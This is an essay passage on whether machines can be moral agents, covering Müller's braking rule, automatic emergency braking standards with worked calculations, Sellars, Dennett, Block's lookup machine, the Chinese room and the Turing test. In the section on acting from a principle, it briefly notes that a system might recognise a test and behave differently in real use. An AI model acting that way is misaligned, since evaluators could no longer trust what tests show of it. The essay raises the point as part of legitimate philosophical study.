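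Semler offers two other explanations. The swindler may be a bad moral agent who understands what he is doing and does it anyway. Or he may be exempt because psychopaths have wider problems governing their conduct, rather than because he lacks affective empathy. Philosophers have also compared psychopaths with autistic people, but they disagree about which kind of empathy autistic people find difficult, so the comparison does little to settle whether moral understanding requires feeling.

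The swindler feels nothing for the pensioners, and their interests make no difference to what he does. Suppose another man feels equally little for them but refuses every scheme that would cost them their savings, even when nobody would find out, because the money is theirs. He seems cold, but it is much harder to call him exempt. This suggests that if the swindler is exempt, it is because moral reasons do not move him. The comparison does not prove that a robot could be a moral agent, since the cold man is conscious and has feelings about other things.

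### Acting from a principle

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) give another account of how a being without feelings might be moved by moral reasons. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls's view that a citizen must be able to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, and they interpret the difference as one of reliability. Suppose a religious group respects other people's freedom of worship while it is a minority. If it does so only because it needs the same protection, it may stop once it becomes the majority, whereas a group committed to the principle will continue. A system without feelings could have an equally lasting disposition, and researchers could test for it in simulated votes by placing the system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might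 recognise the test and behave differently in real use.

But reliable behaviour need not come from the agent's own commitment. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar include software that intercepts forbidden actions among the mechanisms that could produce it. If a system respected people's rights only because such software blocked everything else, it would be like Frankfurt's Jones if Black intervened every time. A system more plausibly acts from a principle when a disposition shapes its own decisions. Their standard also serves a political purpose, since Rawls wanted an account of citizenship that people could accept whatever they believed about the mind. A being might meet that standard and still not deserve blame.

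### What follows for machines

If Véliz is right, no machine without feelings can be a moral agent, and when an algorithm does harm, the blame belongs to the people who designed, commissioned and supervised it. Her view allows for responsible machines in future, because a sentient machine might have values of its own, though she thinks it might need a body. In 2021 she saw too little evidence that algorithms feel anything and put the burden of proof on those who think they do. But *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that theorists disagree deeply about how to test for consciousness in machines. This disagreement makes premise 7 harder to establish for some future machines than for a simple appliance.

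If Semler is right, we could establish that a machine was a moral agent without knowing whether it felt anything. If moral patients must be conscious, a machine that was a moral agent but not conscious could have duties to us while we had none to it. But Semler claims only that such a machine is possible. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which Véliz and Hills supervised, she argues that existing AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions and very little moral competence. Part of her evidence is that language models reasoned badly, but the newest model she discusses is OpenAI's o1 from 2024, so that evidence is out of date.

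Semler's argument from training has held up better over time. Because models learn from people's ratings, she compares one that declines to write a sexist joke to a man who keeps the joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. If the raters had liked sexist jokes, the model would have written them. That may be true, but it concerns how the model acquired its behavior. A kind woman might have become cruel if her parents had praised cruelty, but that doesn't mean she is kind only to win praise. Semler's argument therefore needs her further claim that children learn to reflect critically on moral principles, while models trained in this way do not seem able to.

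Even a machine that met all of Semler's conditions would differ from a human agent. Véliz observes that locking a robot in a cell would not punish it if it did not value freedom. Semler agrees that punishment meant to make wrongdoers suffer seems to require consciousness, though she allows that frustrating a machine's desires might be enough. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025), Semler argues that some decisions should stay with humans, because a machine without consciousness would differ from them in moral status and in what it could feel. For example, the parents of a dying child might want the decision to end treatment made by a doctor who can feel how terrible it is.

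## Toasters and automatic brakes: following a rule and merely fitting one

Müller's own example is much simpler than Semler's robot. In the AI4Europe text, he describes a device that executes this rule:

if H = 1 and M = 0, set B = 1

The same rule can control a toaster or an automatic brake. In the toaster, H is 1 when someone has pressed the button, M is 1 when the heat sensor is above its maximum, and B turns on the heating coils, but nobody thinks the toaster has a duty to heat bread. In the brake, H means "there is a human on the road", M means "the human is moving" and B means "the brake is on", so the rule seems to state a duty to brake for someone who is standing in the way.

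The rule seems to express a duty because of its wording. Müller's English version ends with "to avoid hitting them", but the formula contains only two conditions and a result, none of which corresponds to that purpose. The word "human" also reminds readers that people can be hurt and that hurting them is usually wrong.

Anyone who understood the rule's purpose would also notice that the rule is a bad one. Because M has to be 0, Müller's device would not brake for a man walking across the road and would drive into him. A new bus driver told to brake for people standing in the road would brake for the walking man too, because she knows what the instruction is for.

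### Where the letters get their meaning

The letters in the rule have derived meaning, since they stand for humans and brakes only because people interpret them that way. If an engineer renamed H "x17" throughout the program, the car would behave exactly as before.

Müller's comparison shows that the formula alone does not determine what H is about, but something in the car may still be about humans. The car's H depends on a camera and changes when a person steps into the road, whereas the toaster's H depends on a button. The car's connection to people would remain even if everyone forgot what the letter stood for, and some philosophers think that meaning comes at least partly from connections of this kind.

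But a connection does not explain how the device could be *wrong*. Keshet compares a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one with a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. The person is mistaken, while the thermometer is only malfunctioning, and it counts as malfunctioning only because people made it to show the temperature.

Regulators test automatic brakes on a track with a dummy pedestrian, and engineers count it as a success when the car brakes for the dummy. If the car braked on a motorway for a cardboard figure in the next lane, its owner might complain of a false alarm. The signal inside the car could be the same both times, so whether the braking is a success or a false alarm depends on what people wanted the car to do. A human driver who took the cardboard figure for a person would be mistaken whatever anyone else wanted, and she would realise it herself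 when she saw that it was cardboard.

### Acting on the idea of a rule

Immanuel Kant drew a similar distinction in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. A dropped plate falls according to the law of gravity but has no idea of it. A woman who keeps a promise because she thinks promises ought to be kept acts on her idea of a law.

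Kant also distinguished between acting *from* duty and merely acting in conformity with it. His example is a shopkeeper who charges children the same price as everyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper acts on an idea of a rule, but the rule is about profit. Müller's device does not do even this, because it has no idea of any rule.

The device differs from the falling plate because an engineer understood the rule and stored it in the device, where it helps cause what the device does. Executing a rule is therefore more than fitting one, but the engineer is the one who understands the rule.

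It is harder to say what understanding a rule consists of. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learnt to add 2 repeatedly. He gets as far as 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he answers that he is going on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". A second rule for interpreting the first might not help, since he could misunderstand that one too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in how they act within shared practices.

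A machine's behaviour will always fit many rules, so what it has done so far cannot prove that it is following the one we have in mind. But people usually follow rules without having any formula in mind, so it would be unfair to require a machine to have one.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described something between fitting a rule and following it. Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a 1974 passage in which he calls behaviour *pattern-governed* if it shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to behave that way and weakened contrary tendencies. Those who behave this way need not intend the pattern. One of Sellars's examples was the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to food. Bees dance in that shape because it helped earlier bees find food, not because they intend it. Similarly, a toddler may say "red" when she sees red things because her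 parents praise her for it.

Sellars also held that a standard for judging things often gives somebody a duty, and that duties apply only to those who can grasp them. If clocks ought to strike on the hour, clockmakers ought to make clocks that do. Likewise, brakes ought to stop cars for pedestrians, and engineers ought to build brakes that do. This fits Müller's view that the obligations belong to the people who make machines.

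### A real automatic brake

Many new cars have a more elaborate version of Müller's device. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes how it works. Sensors detect what is ahead, and the system calculates how far away it is and how fast the car is approaching it. If a crash may be imminent, the system warns the driver. If she does not brake, the system does, and if she brakes too weakly, it adds force. The rule requires systems to brake for pedestrians at speeds above 10 km/h. This requirement applies up to 45 miles per hour (about 72 km/h), according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

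*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) defines the *time to collision* as the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a person standing 30 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds.

time to collision = 30 / 20 = 1.5 seconds

A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. On a dry road, 8 m/s² is realistic for hard braking. According to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft standard *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a dry road with good grip should allow at least 9 m/s² if the car's brakes can achieve it.

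braking distance = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

That leaves 5 metres, which the car covers in 5/20 = 0.25 seconds. The brakes must therefore be fully on within a quarter of a second, although the collision is 1.5 seconds away. If they start after half a second, the car has already travelled 10 metres and hits the person at about 32 km/h.

Gentler braking would not be enough. The UN regulation requires a braking demand of at least 5 m/s², and a proposed amendment keeps that minimum, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026). At that rate, the car would need 40 metres to stop and would hit the person at 36 km/h even if it began braking at once. The regulation does not require systems to handle this case, because its pedestrian requirements apply only at speeds from 20 to 60 km/h. Under the 2020 version, a car that approaches the test dummy at 60 km/h may still pass if it hits the dummy at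 45 km/h.

An engineer could turn the calculation into a rule for the brake:

if distance ≤ v²/2a + v × delay, brake

Here "delay" is the time the brakes need to take effect. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the right-hand side is 25 + 5 = 30 metres, so the car has to brake now. This rule is longer than Müller's, but it contains nothing about harm, and the same formula could stop a trolley from bumping into a warehouse wall.

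Under the UN regulation, the driver must be able to interrupt the braking, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard. The system would then release the brakes whether she was escaping a lorry behind her or had panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. It reacts to the pedal and cannot detect her reasons, so it is not reasons-responsive in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

Most of the difficulty lies in the H in Müller's rule. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, says truckers have reported that the shadow of an overpass could set off their brakes, and that NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints of Freightliner trucks braking with no obstacle in the road. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline for manufacturers to meet its new standard from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports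 that the agency cited tests in which systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light.

Braking for a shadow is clearly an error, and here too the standard is a human one. Under the United Nations text, manufacturers are to avoid automatic braking where "the driver would not recognise an impending collision", so a false reaction is defined by what a person would recognise.

### A car that ranks outcomes

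Müller writes that for a toaster, burnt toast is just as good as crispy brown toast, because the toaster "does not evaluate the environment at all". He says the same of an autonomous car. This is hard to accept if the car has a planner that scores its options and compares them.

Suppose the car is approaching a parked van that might hide a child. To keep the sum short, the planner considers only the risk of a collision and the passengers' discomfort, on a scale from 0 to 10. It computes

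cost = w × collision risk + discomfort

where w is the weight on collisions, and takes the option with the lowest cost.

| | Collision risk | Discomfort | Cost if w = 100 | Cost if w = 1,000 | Cost if w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 2% | 0 | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| Slow down gently | 0.4% | 2 | 2.4 | 6 | 42 |
| Brake hard | 0.3% | 9 | 9.3 | 12 | 39 |

The car drives past the van at full speed with a weight of 100, slows down gently with 1,000, and brakes hard with 10,000. In each case the planner ranks the options and never scores a collision the same as a smooth ride. If "evaluate" means comparing possible outcomes by some standard, the car does evaluate its environment, and Müller's sentence about it is false.

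But an engineer could give the toaster a planner too. It could watch the bread with a camera and minimise the combined penalty for burning and waiting. This toaster would rank burnt toast below brown toast. It is hard to believe that it cares about toast when the old one did not, and even harder that it has a duty not to burn the bread. Ranking outcomes is therefore not enough to count as valuing them in any sense that matters for obligation.

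Müller writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that current AI has preferences but no "real values", since it cannot reflect on them or change them. The planner seems to lack real values in this sense. Suppose its engineers forgot to include people in wheelchairs when they measured collision risk. Someone who valued people's safety would be appalled to discover the omission and would correct it. The planner cannot discover it, because it has no concept of safety apart from the measured risk. If it estimated its weights from recordings of reckless drivers, it would only learn to give collisions a lower weight.

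An inability to reflect cannot be the whole explanation, though. A dog that waits at the door for its owner seems to value the owner's company, and it cannot reflect on its values either. The difference between the dog and the planner may be that the dog feels something, which was Véliz's point. If so, a machine could lack real values for two reasons, and giving it the ability to revise its goals would remove only one.

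### Do neurons follow rules too?

In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a simplified model of a nerve cell. A cell fires if the number of active exciting inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibiting input is active. A cell with one exciting input H, one inhibiting input M and a threshold of 1 fires exactly when H = 1 and M = 0, so Müller's braking rule also describes a model neuron.

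Real neurons are much more complicated, but a single neuron presumably does not understand what it is doing or have any duties. If having parts that mechanically fit rules prevented a thing from being responsible, people could not be responsible either.

Müller could answer that a neuron only fits a rule that scientists wrote to describe it, while a computer executes a rule that somebody put there. That is a real difference in where the rule came from, but it does not make the neuron any better at understanding what it does. A better answer is that Müller's rule is all there is to the toaster, whereas a person has billions of neurons, organised so that she can understand things and act for reasons. This answer keeps the toaster free of obligations, but it no longer excludes every machine, because computers also have many parts that people can organise in different ways.

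The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article notes that philosophers sometimes deny that programmed agents are full agents because they are "competent without comprehension", like the neurons in a brain. It cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the idea in a 2017 book to defend a more permissive view. Termites build elaborate mounds without any plan. The architect Antoni Gaudí designed a church that looks rather like one, and he understood what he was designing, though his brain cells understood no more than termites do. Dennett concluded that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of many competences that work together. If he was right, "competent without comprehension" describes the toaster accurately but gives no reason to think that a machine could never comprehend anything.

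### The thermostat's three beliefs

In 1979, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He said it could believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, but he thought the simple case would help clarify what it means to say that more complicated machines believe things.

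The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a science of the mind should explain how people differ from thermostats, and that it cannot do so if it starts by assuming that thermostats have beliefs. In the same paper he introduced the Chinese room, a thought experiment about handling symbols without understanding them.

The difference is easiest to see in what a belief leads to. A landlady who believes a flat is too cold can infer that the baby who lives there will be uncomfortable, suspect that the thermometer is broken, shut a window or call a plumber. The thermostat's "too cold" state only turns on the heating. Even if we call this state a belief, the thermostat has no beliefs about babies or about what it is doing, so it would not meet the epistemic condition for responsibility.

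In a 1981 essay, Dennett considered what would change if engineers gave a thermostat more abilities. A simple thermostat could control a car's speed instead of a room's temperature if it had a different sensor and output, because nothing inside it is specific to heat. But engineers could let it detect whether the windows are open, recognise the tenants and order its own fuel. The more it can detect and do, the harder it becomes to connect it to something else without reorganising its insides.

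The same is true of Müller's comparison. His braking rule can also run a toaster because it consists only of two conditions and a result, a pattern that almost anything fits. A planner that expects pedestrians to pause at a kerb and cars to stop at a red light could not run a toaster, even if we renamed its parts. The planner's structure limits what its states could be about in a way that the braking rule's does not.

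But something can limit how we interpret it without understanding anything. A detailed street map of Lisbon fits no other city, yet it has no knowledge of Lisbon. A car with a stored map does more, because it steers by the map and can correct it when it finds a street closed. Critics can reply that this only makes the car a more complicated instrument. Keshet argues that even complex organisation does not by itself make a system's states meaningful *for the system*, and that treating a machine as if it had beliefs helps us predict its behaviour without showing that it has beliefs.

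However, Keshet takes no position on what this kind of meaning physically consists of, and allows that it may have a physical basis. If some physical organisation gives people's thoughts their meaning, a critic of machines needs to explain which of its features matter and why a computer could not have them. One feature Keshet mentions is contact with the world through the senses and movement. This counts against a program that has only ever processed text, but much less against a car, which has cameras and wheels.

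### When nobody wrote the rule

Engineers do not normally write down what makes H equal 1. They train a detector on many pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians, until its answers match the marks. The resulting behaviour is close to what Sellars called pattern-governed. The detector responds to pedestrians because training strengthened that response.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning can make an important difference to meaning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he points out that a thermostat turns on the heating when a metal strip bends because an engineer knew that the bending indicates the temperature and connected the strip accordingly. What the strip indicates therefore explains the engineer's decision. A rat, by contrast, can learn to press a lever when it hears a tone because doing so then brings food. The state in the rat's brain that indicates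 the tone comes to control its movements *because* it indicates the tone. Dretske thought that such a state has a meaning of its own, which helps to explain what the rat does.

A trained detector is more like the rat than the thermostat in this respect, and its states may depend less on an engineer's explicit rule than the thermostat's do. But people still decided which of its answers were right, by marking the pictures. The rat gets food or goes hungry whatever the experimenter thinks of its performance, while the detector loses nothing if it misses a pedestrian.

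Learning also makes it uncertain which rule the system fits. Suppose everyone in the training pictures was walking in sunshine. The detector may have learnt to respond to upright figures with shadows. That rule fits the pictures as well as "pedestrian" does, just as the odd rule fitted the pupil's numbers up to 1000, but a detector that learnt it will miss people at night. A teacher could tell a human trainee that she meant people with or without shadows, and the trainee would know what to do after dark. The detector cannot use that explanation, so the engineers have to train it on pictures taken at night.

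A language model can use explanations. If someone shows it Müller's rule and says the rule is meant to protect people, the model can point out that the rule fails to protect the man walking across the road. The bus driver could see this, but Müller's device could not. For Sellars, mature speakers can also state the rules of their language and criticise themselves and others for breaking them, and a language model can produce such criticism too.

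Suppose the developers had swapped the words "human" and "toast" throughout the training text. A model trained only on that text would learn the same relations between words, and would write that drivers have a duty to brake for toast. A child who grew up among people who spoke this way would say the same, but she would also have seen people cry when they were hurt. The model's "toast" would be connected to people only through what others had written about them. Many current models also process images, which gives them another connection, although Keshet cites studies in which such models relied too much on text and too little on the images.

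## From acting like a person to being like one

When a brick falls on a woman's foot and she screams, the people around her conclude that she is in pain. In the AI4Europe text, Müller rejects the same inference about machines because it ignores the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. He calls it a "behaviourist trap" and thinks Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom have fallen into it over intelligence, Daniel Dennett over intention, and Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson over ethics. If the inference is good for the woman but not for a machine that behaves as she does, the difference must lie in something other than behaviour.

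### Two kinds of behaviourism

Behaviourism started as a view about how psychologists should work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, John B. Watson proposed in his 1913 manifesto that they give up introspection, in which people observe their own minds, and study outward behaviour instead. B. F. Skinner later excluded processes inside the body as well. A psychologist using this method can measure how quickly a rat learns to avoid a shock without taking a view on what the shock feels like.

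The other kind is a theory of what mental words mean, and its best-known source is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism, this theory holds that to say a man believes something is to say what he might do in particular situations, not that he is in some internal state. Ryle compared mental words to "brittle". To call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not that some further event is happening inside it.

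This theory has serious problems. If Brad keeps quarrelling with his girlfriend's colleagues, his friends may suspect that jealousy is the cause. But Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, points out that if Brad's jealousy just is his tendency to behave like this, it cannot also cause the tendency, since nothing causes itself. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes another objection, from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. A man who wants an ice cream will normally take one he is offered, but not if he thinks it is axle grease or would rather not owe the giver a favour. So we cannot say what a desire will make someone do without mentioning his beliefs and other desires. Even plain descriptions of behaviour often assume something about the mind. In another essay, Block observes that the movements of a person throwing something could,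 with a different mental cause, be a dance to get rid of ants.

Müller attacks the inference from behaviour to feeling, which is not part of Watson's method or Ryle's theory. A psychologist like Watson would record the scream and draw no conclusion about how the woman felt. For Ryle, once we knew everything she was inclined to do, there would be no hidden pain left to infer. People who infer pain from a scream treat the scream as evidence of something beyond behaviour. Doctors and vets do this every day without being behaviourists of either kind. The name "behaviourist trap" is therefore misleading, but Müller could still be right that a machine's behaviour is poor evidence.

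### How people know about other minds

Nobody can feel another person's pain, which raises the question of how we know that other people feel any. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. In 1865, John Stuart Mill answered it with an argument from analogy. A man who drops a brick on his own foot finds that the blow causes pain and the pain makes him scream. When he sees a brick land on someone else's foot and hears her scream, he concludes that she felt pain between the blow and the scream, as he did.

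Mill drew this conclusion because other people behave as he does and have bodies like his. Müller calls the inference "because a system behaves like me, it is like me" a trap, but that inference is simpler than Mill's because it relies on behaviour alone.

A common objection is that the man has checked only one case, which is too few to support a conclusion about all the others. Many philosophers therefore prefer to say that we infer other minds as the best explanation of what we observe. In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, a reply to the legal scholar John Danaher, Smids (2020) gives the example of a mother who feeds her child fruit and says that she wants the child to grow up healthy. The best explanation is that she loves the child and believes that fruit is healthy. This kind of inference also works for animals that behave very differently from us. A hamster and a lion react to injury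 differently from each other and from people, but pain explains both animals' reactions.

How good an explanation is depends on its rivals. The scream of the woman under the brick is good evidence of pain because of what else we know about her. She has nerves running from her foot to her brain, as other people do, and she shares their evolutionary history. People who can describe what they feel report pain from similar injuries. Nobody built her to scream at falling bricks, and although she could be acting, she would need a reason.

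### A scream and a sentence

The difference between the woman and a language model becomes clearer with some arithmetic. How far a piece of behaviour should change our minds about pain depends on how much likelier it is with pain than without:

odds of pain afterwards = odds of pain before × (chance of the behaviour with pain / chance of the behaviour without pain)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. The numbers in the table are hypothetical. The last two columns give the probability of pain once the behaviour is observed, starting from 50% and 1% respectively.

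| Behaviour | Chance with pain | Chance without pain | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman screams when a brick hits her foot | 80% | 0.4% | 200 | 99.5% | 67% |
| A footballer screams after a light tackle | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% | 2% |
| A text predictor writes "Ow, that hurts!" | 51% | 50% | 1.02 | 50.5% | 1.02% |

For the woman, 80% divided by 0.4% is 200, so even odds become 200 to 1. The footballer's scream is weaker evidence because screaming might win him a free kick. In the third case, a user has told a language model that a brick has fallen on its foot. The model learnt from many sentences in which people say they are hurt, so it would probably produce one in reply whether or not it felt anything. Its reply is therefore almost no evidence that it feels pain.

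A ratio close to 1 barely changes the probability, so the sentence is not evidence *against* pain either. The same applies to a model that writes "I am a program and feel nothing", if its developers trained it to answer that way. The argument from training therefore leaves open whether language models feel anything, and we have to decide on other grounds how likely it is that they do. The 1% in the table is only an example, but it matches the median answer in a survey that asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience already existed in 2024. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey, which found a median of 25% for 2034.

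A long conversation would not help much either, because the same training explains all of the model's sentences about pain. If a hundred such sentences were independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.02, their combined ratio would be about 7. But since they are not independent, someone who has accepted that training explains the first sentence learns little from the other ninety-nine.

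People do not usually make such calculations, and they see minds easily. In an experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving triangles and a circle, and the viewers described a story of pursuit, fear and escape. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program found "father" and replied with a stock question, such as what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private.

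Freire and colleagues call the same tendency with language models *linguistic pareidolia*, after the way people see faces in clouds. They add that this tendency does not make every psychological description of a machine false. A cloud that looks like a face is never a face, but a particular machine may or may not understand something, and we have to find out by some means other than our impression of its words.

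### Spartans and pretenders

Some philosophers have argued that no amount of behaviour could be enough for something to have a mind, however it was trained. In 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain as intensely as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. In a more extreme version, they never admit to pain either. If these people are possible, someone can be in pain without any tendency to show it.

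The super-spartan example proves only that pain can occur without the usual behaviour. As Block notes, to show that the behaviour is not enough for pain, we have to reverse the example and imagine perfect pretenders who scream and limp all their lives without feeling anything.

Ryle's followers can reply that the two groups differ from ordinary people in their behaviour if we count what they *would* do. A super-spartan in pain would scream if he stopped thinking that screaming was shameful, and a pretender would stop limping if she no longer wanted to deceive anyone. This reply is plausible, but it explains pain in terms of shame and desire, which are the kind of mental states the theory was supposed to replace.

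Block thinks the example of a pretender shows that pain behaviour is not enough for pain, but he needed a different example to show that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something stupid could pretend perfectly to be clever, since pretending that well would itself take intelligence.

### A machine that looks up every reply

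Block's machine has to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks all make sense, perhaps choosing the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds those that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It would always answer sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good joke, a programmer thought of it beforehand.

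The list would be very long. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations

This is more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gets a much larger number by allowing longer remarks. He estimates that a person could type more than 10³⁶⁷ different things at each turn. Fifty turns would give more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ branches, although McDermott gives the total as about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

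Block replies that the look-up machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable exception refutes a definition. That seems right, but refuting an inference from evidence takes more than a conceivable exception. A fossil is good evidence of an animal even though a pile of atoms could conceivably have taken that shape by chance. If no look-up machine of this size can exist, an hour of sensible conversation is still good evidence that whatever produced it was doing more than looking up replies.

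McDermott's main reply is that the machine may not be as stupid as it looks. Suppose scientists had written a program that worked the same way as a human mind. A second program could in principle turn it, step by step and without understanding anything, into an enormous table that gave the same answers. Programmers often make such changes to speed up software. If we thought the original program had thoughts, McDermott argues, we should not deny them to the faster version. A critic could answer that the thinking took place while the second program was filling in the table, just as a student who works out every answer at home does no arithmetic when she reads them aloud in class. Hanoch Ben-Yami raises a different objection in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

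If Block's example works, Müller is right that mechanisms matter. But the example does not show that machines in general lack minds, and Block did not think it did. He imagined Martians whose brains process information quite differently from ours but who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and he thought it would be mere prejudice to call them unintelligent. He also allowed that a machine with its own general methods of learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, rather than its programmers' intelligence.

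A language model differs from Block's machine because it is too small to store a reply to everything that anyone might say. Even a trillion adjustable numbers is only 10¹², far short of 10¹⁵⁰⁰. To answer remarks that nobody has made before, a model has to use patterns that apply to many cases. McDermott reports that, for this reason, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that a test of intelligence should limit the size of the program. Still, a model can memorise many passages and combine them with shortcuts, so it could do more than look up replies without understanding what they mean.

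### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment concerns that understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, and people outside push questions written in Chinese under the door. He uses an English rulebook to match the shapes on the paper to other shapes, which he copies out and pushes back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer whose program works like the rulebook does not understand Chinese either, since it does only what the man does.

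Searle's Chinese room shows more directly than Block's machine why behaviour might convince people without being enough for understanding. Its rulebook also doesn't have to list finished answers, because the man could follow rules as complicated as those of any program, including one that learns.

The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only part of the system. He understands no more than a single nerve cell does, but the man, the rules and the stored notes together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the man's ignorance proves little, because by carrying out the rules he might be supporting a second mind whose thoughts he does not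 share. This sounds strange, but it is not clearly stranger than billions of cells supporting a mind.

Searle also considered the objection that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so we should be equally willing to say that the room understands it. He replied that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The reply is fair, but anyone facing an unfamiliar machine still has to ask how they would know whether it understands.

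### Turing's polite convention

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block calls this a behaviourist definition of intelligence. McDermott disagrees because Turing presented passing the test as sufficient for intelligence, not necessary, and because Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that the question of whether machines could pass was "not the same as" the question of whether they think.

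The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. He said the same is true of people, but instead of arguing about it endlessly, we usually have "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested that most people would sooner extend this convention to a successful machine than doubt one another's minds.

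But we credit other people with minds because their bodies and origins support the inference, not just to be polite. A machine that passes a typed test may have neither a similar body nor a similar history. We would also have to judge Turing's machine differently if it had learnt from people's conversations. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when they told the language model GPT-4.5 to play a human character, judges in five-minute conversations took it for the human more often than they picked the real person. Developers had trained the model on human writing, so the result shows how well it imitates people in a short exchange, but is much weaker evidence that it has whatever makes people write as they do.

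The test is better suited to some mental abilities than to others. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine that has written a sonnet why its first line compares someone to a summer's day, and whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Answering many new questions of this kind well is close to what we mean by understanding a poem, even if the machine learned from other people, as students do. Pain is different, because someone can answer every question about it without being in any. Behaviour is therefore good evidence of whether a machine meets Müller's requirement that a responsible agent know what it is doing. It is much weaker evidence of sentience, which he added to his conditions later.

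### Is Dennett in the trap?

Dennett, who studied under Ryle, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we rely on what the thing is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, we suppose that it has certain beliefs and goals and work out what it should do given them. It is easier to guess a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing the electric currents in the computer.

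Freire and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. Dennett made a stronger claim in "True Believers" (1981). He argued that if taking this stance lets us reliably predict a wide range of a system's behaviour, then the system has beliefs, and there is nothing more to having them. He still considered beliefs real. In his example, a Martian who could calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body would miss a real pattern if it did not notice that he was placing an order, which he could have done by telephone or by letter.

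Like Müller, Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne class Dennett with the behaviourists, in their paper "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism". Dennett replied to them and other critics in *Get Real*. The comparison has some basis. Dennett agreed with Ryle that when we attribute a belief to someone, we are not guessing at a hidden object in the head, but he did not try to translate each belief into a list of actions. On his view, we attribute many beliefs and desires together and can predict behaviour only from the combination, so the man who refuses the axle grease is no problem for him.

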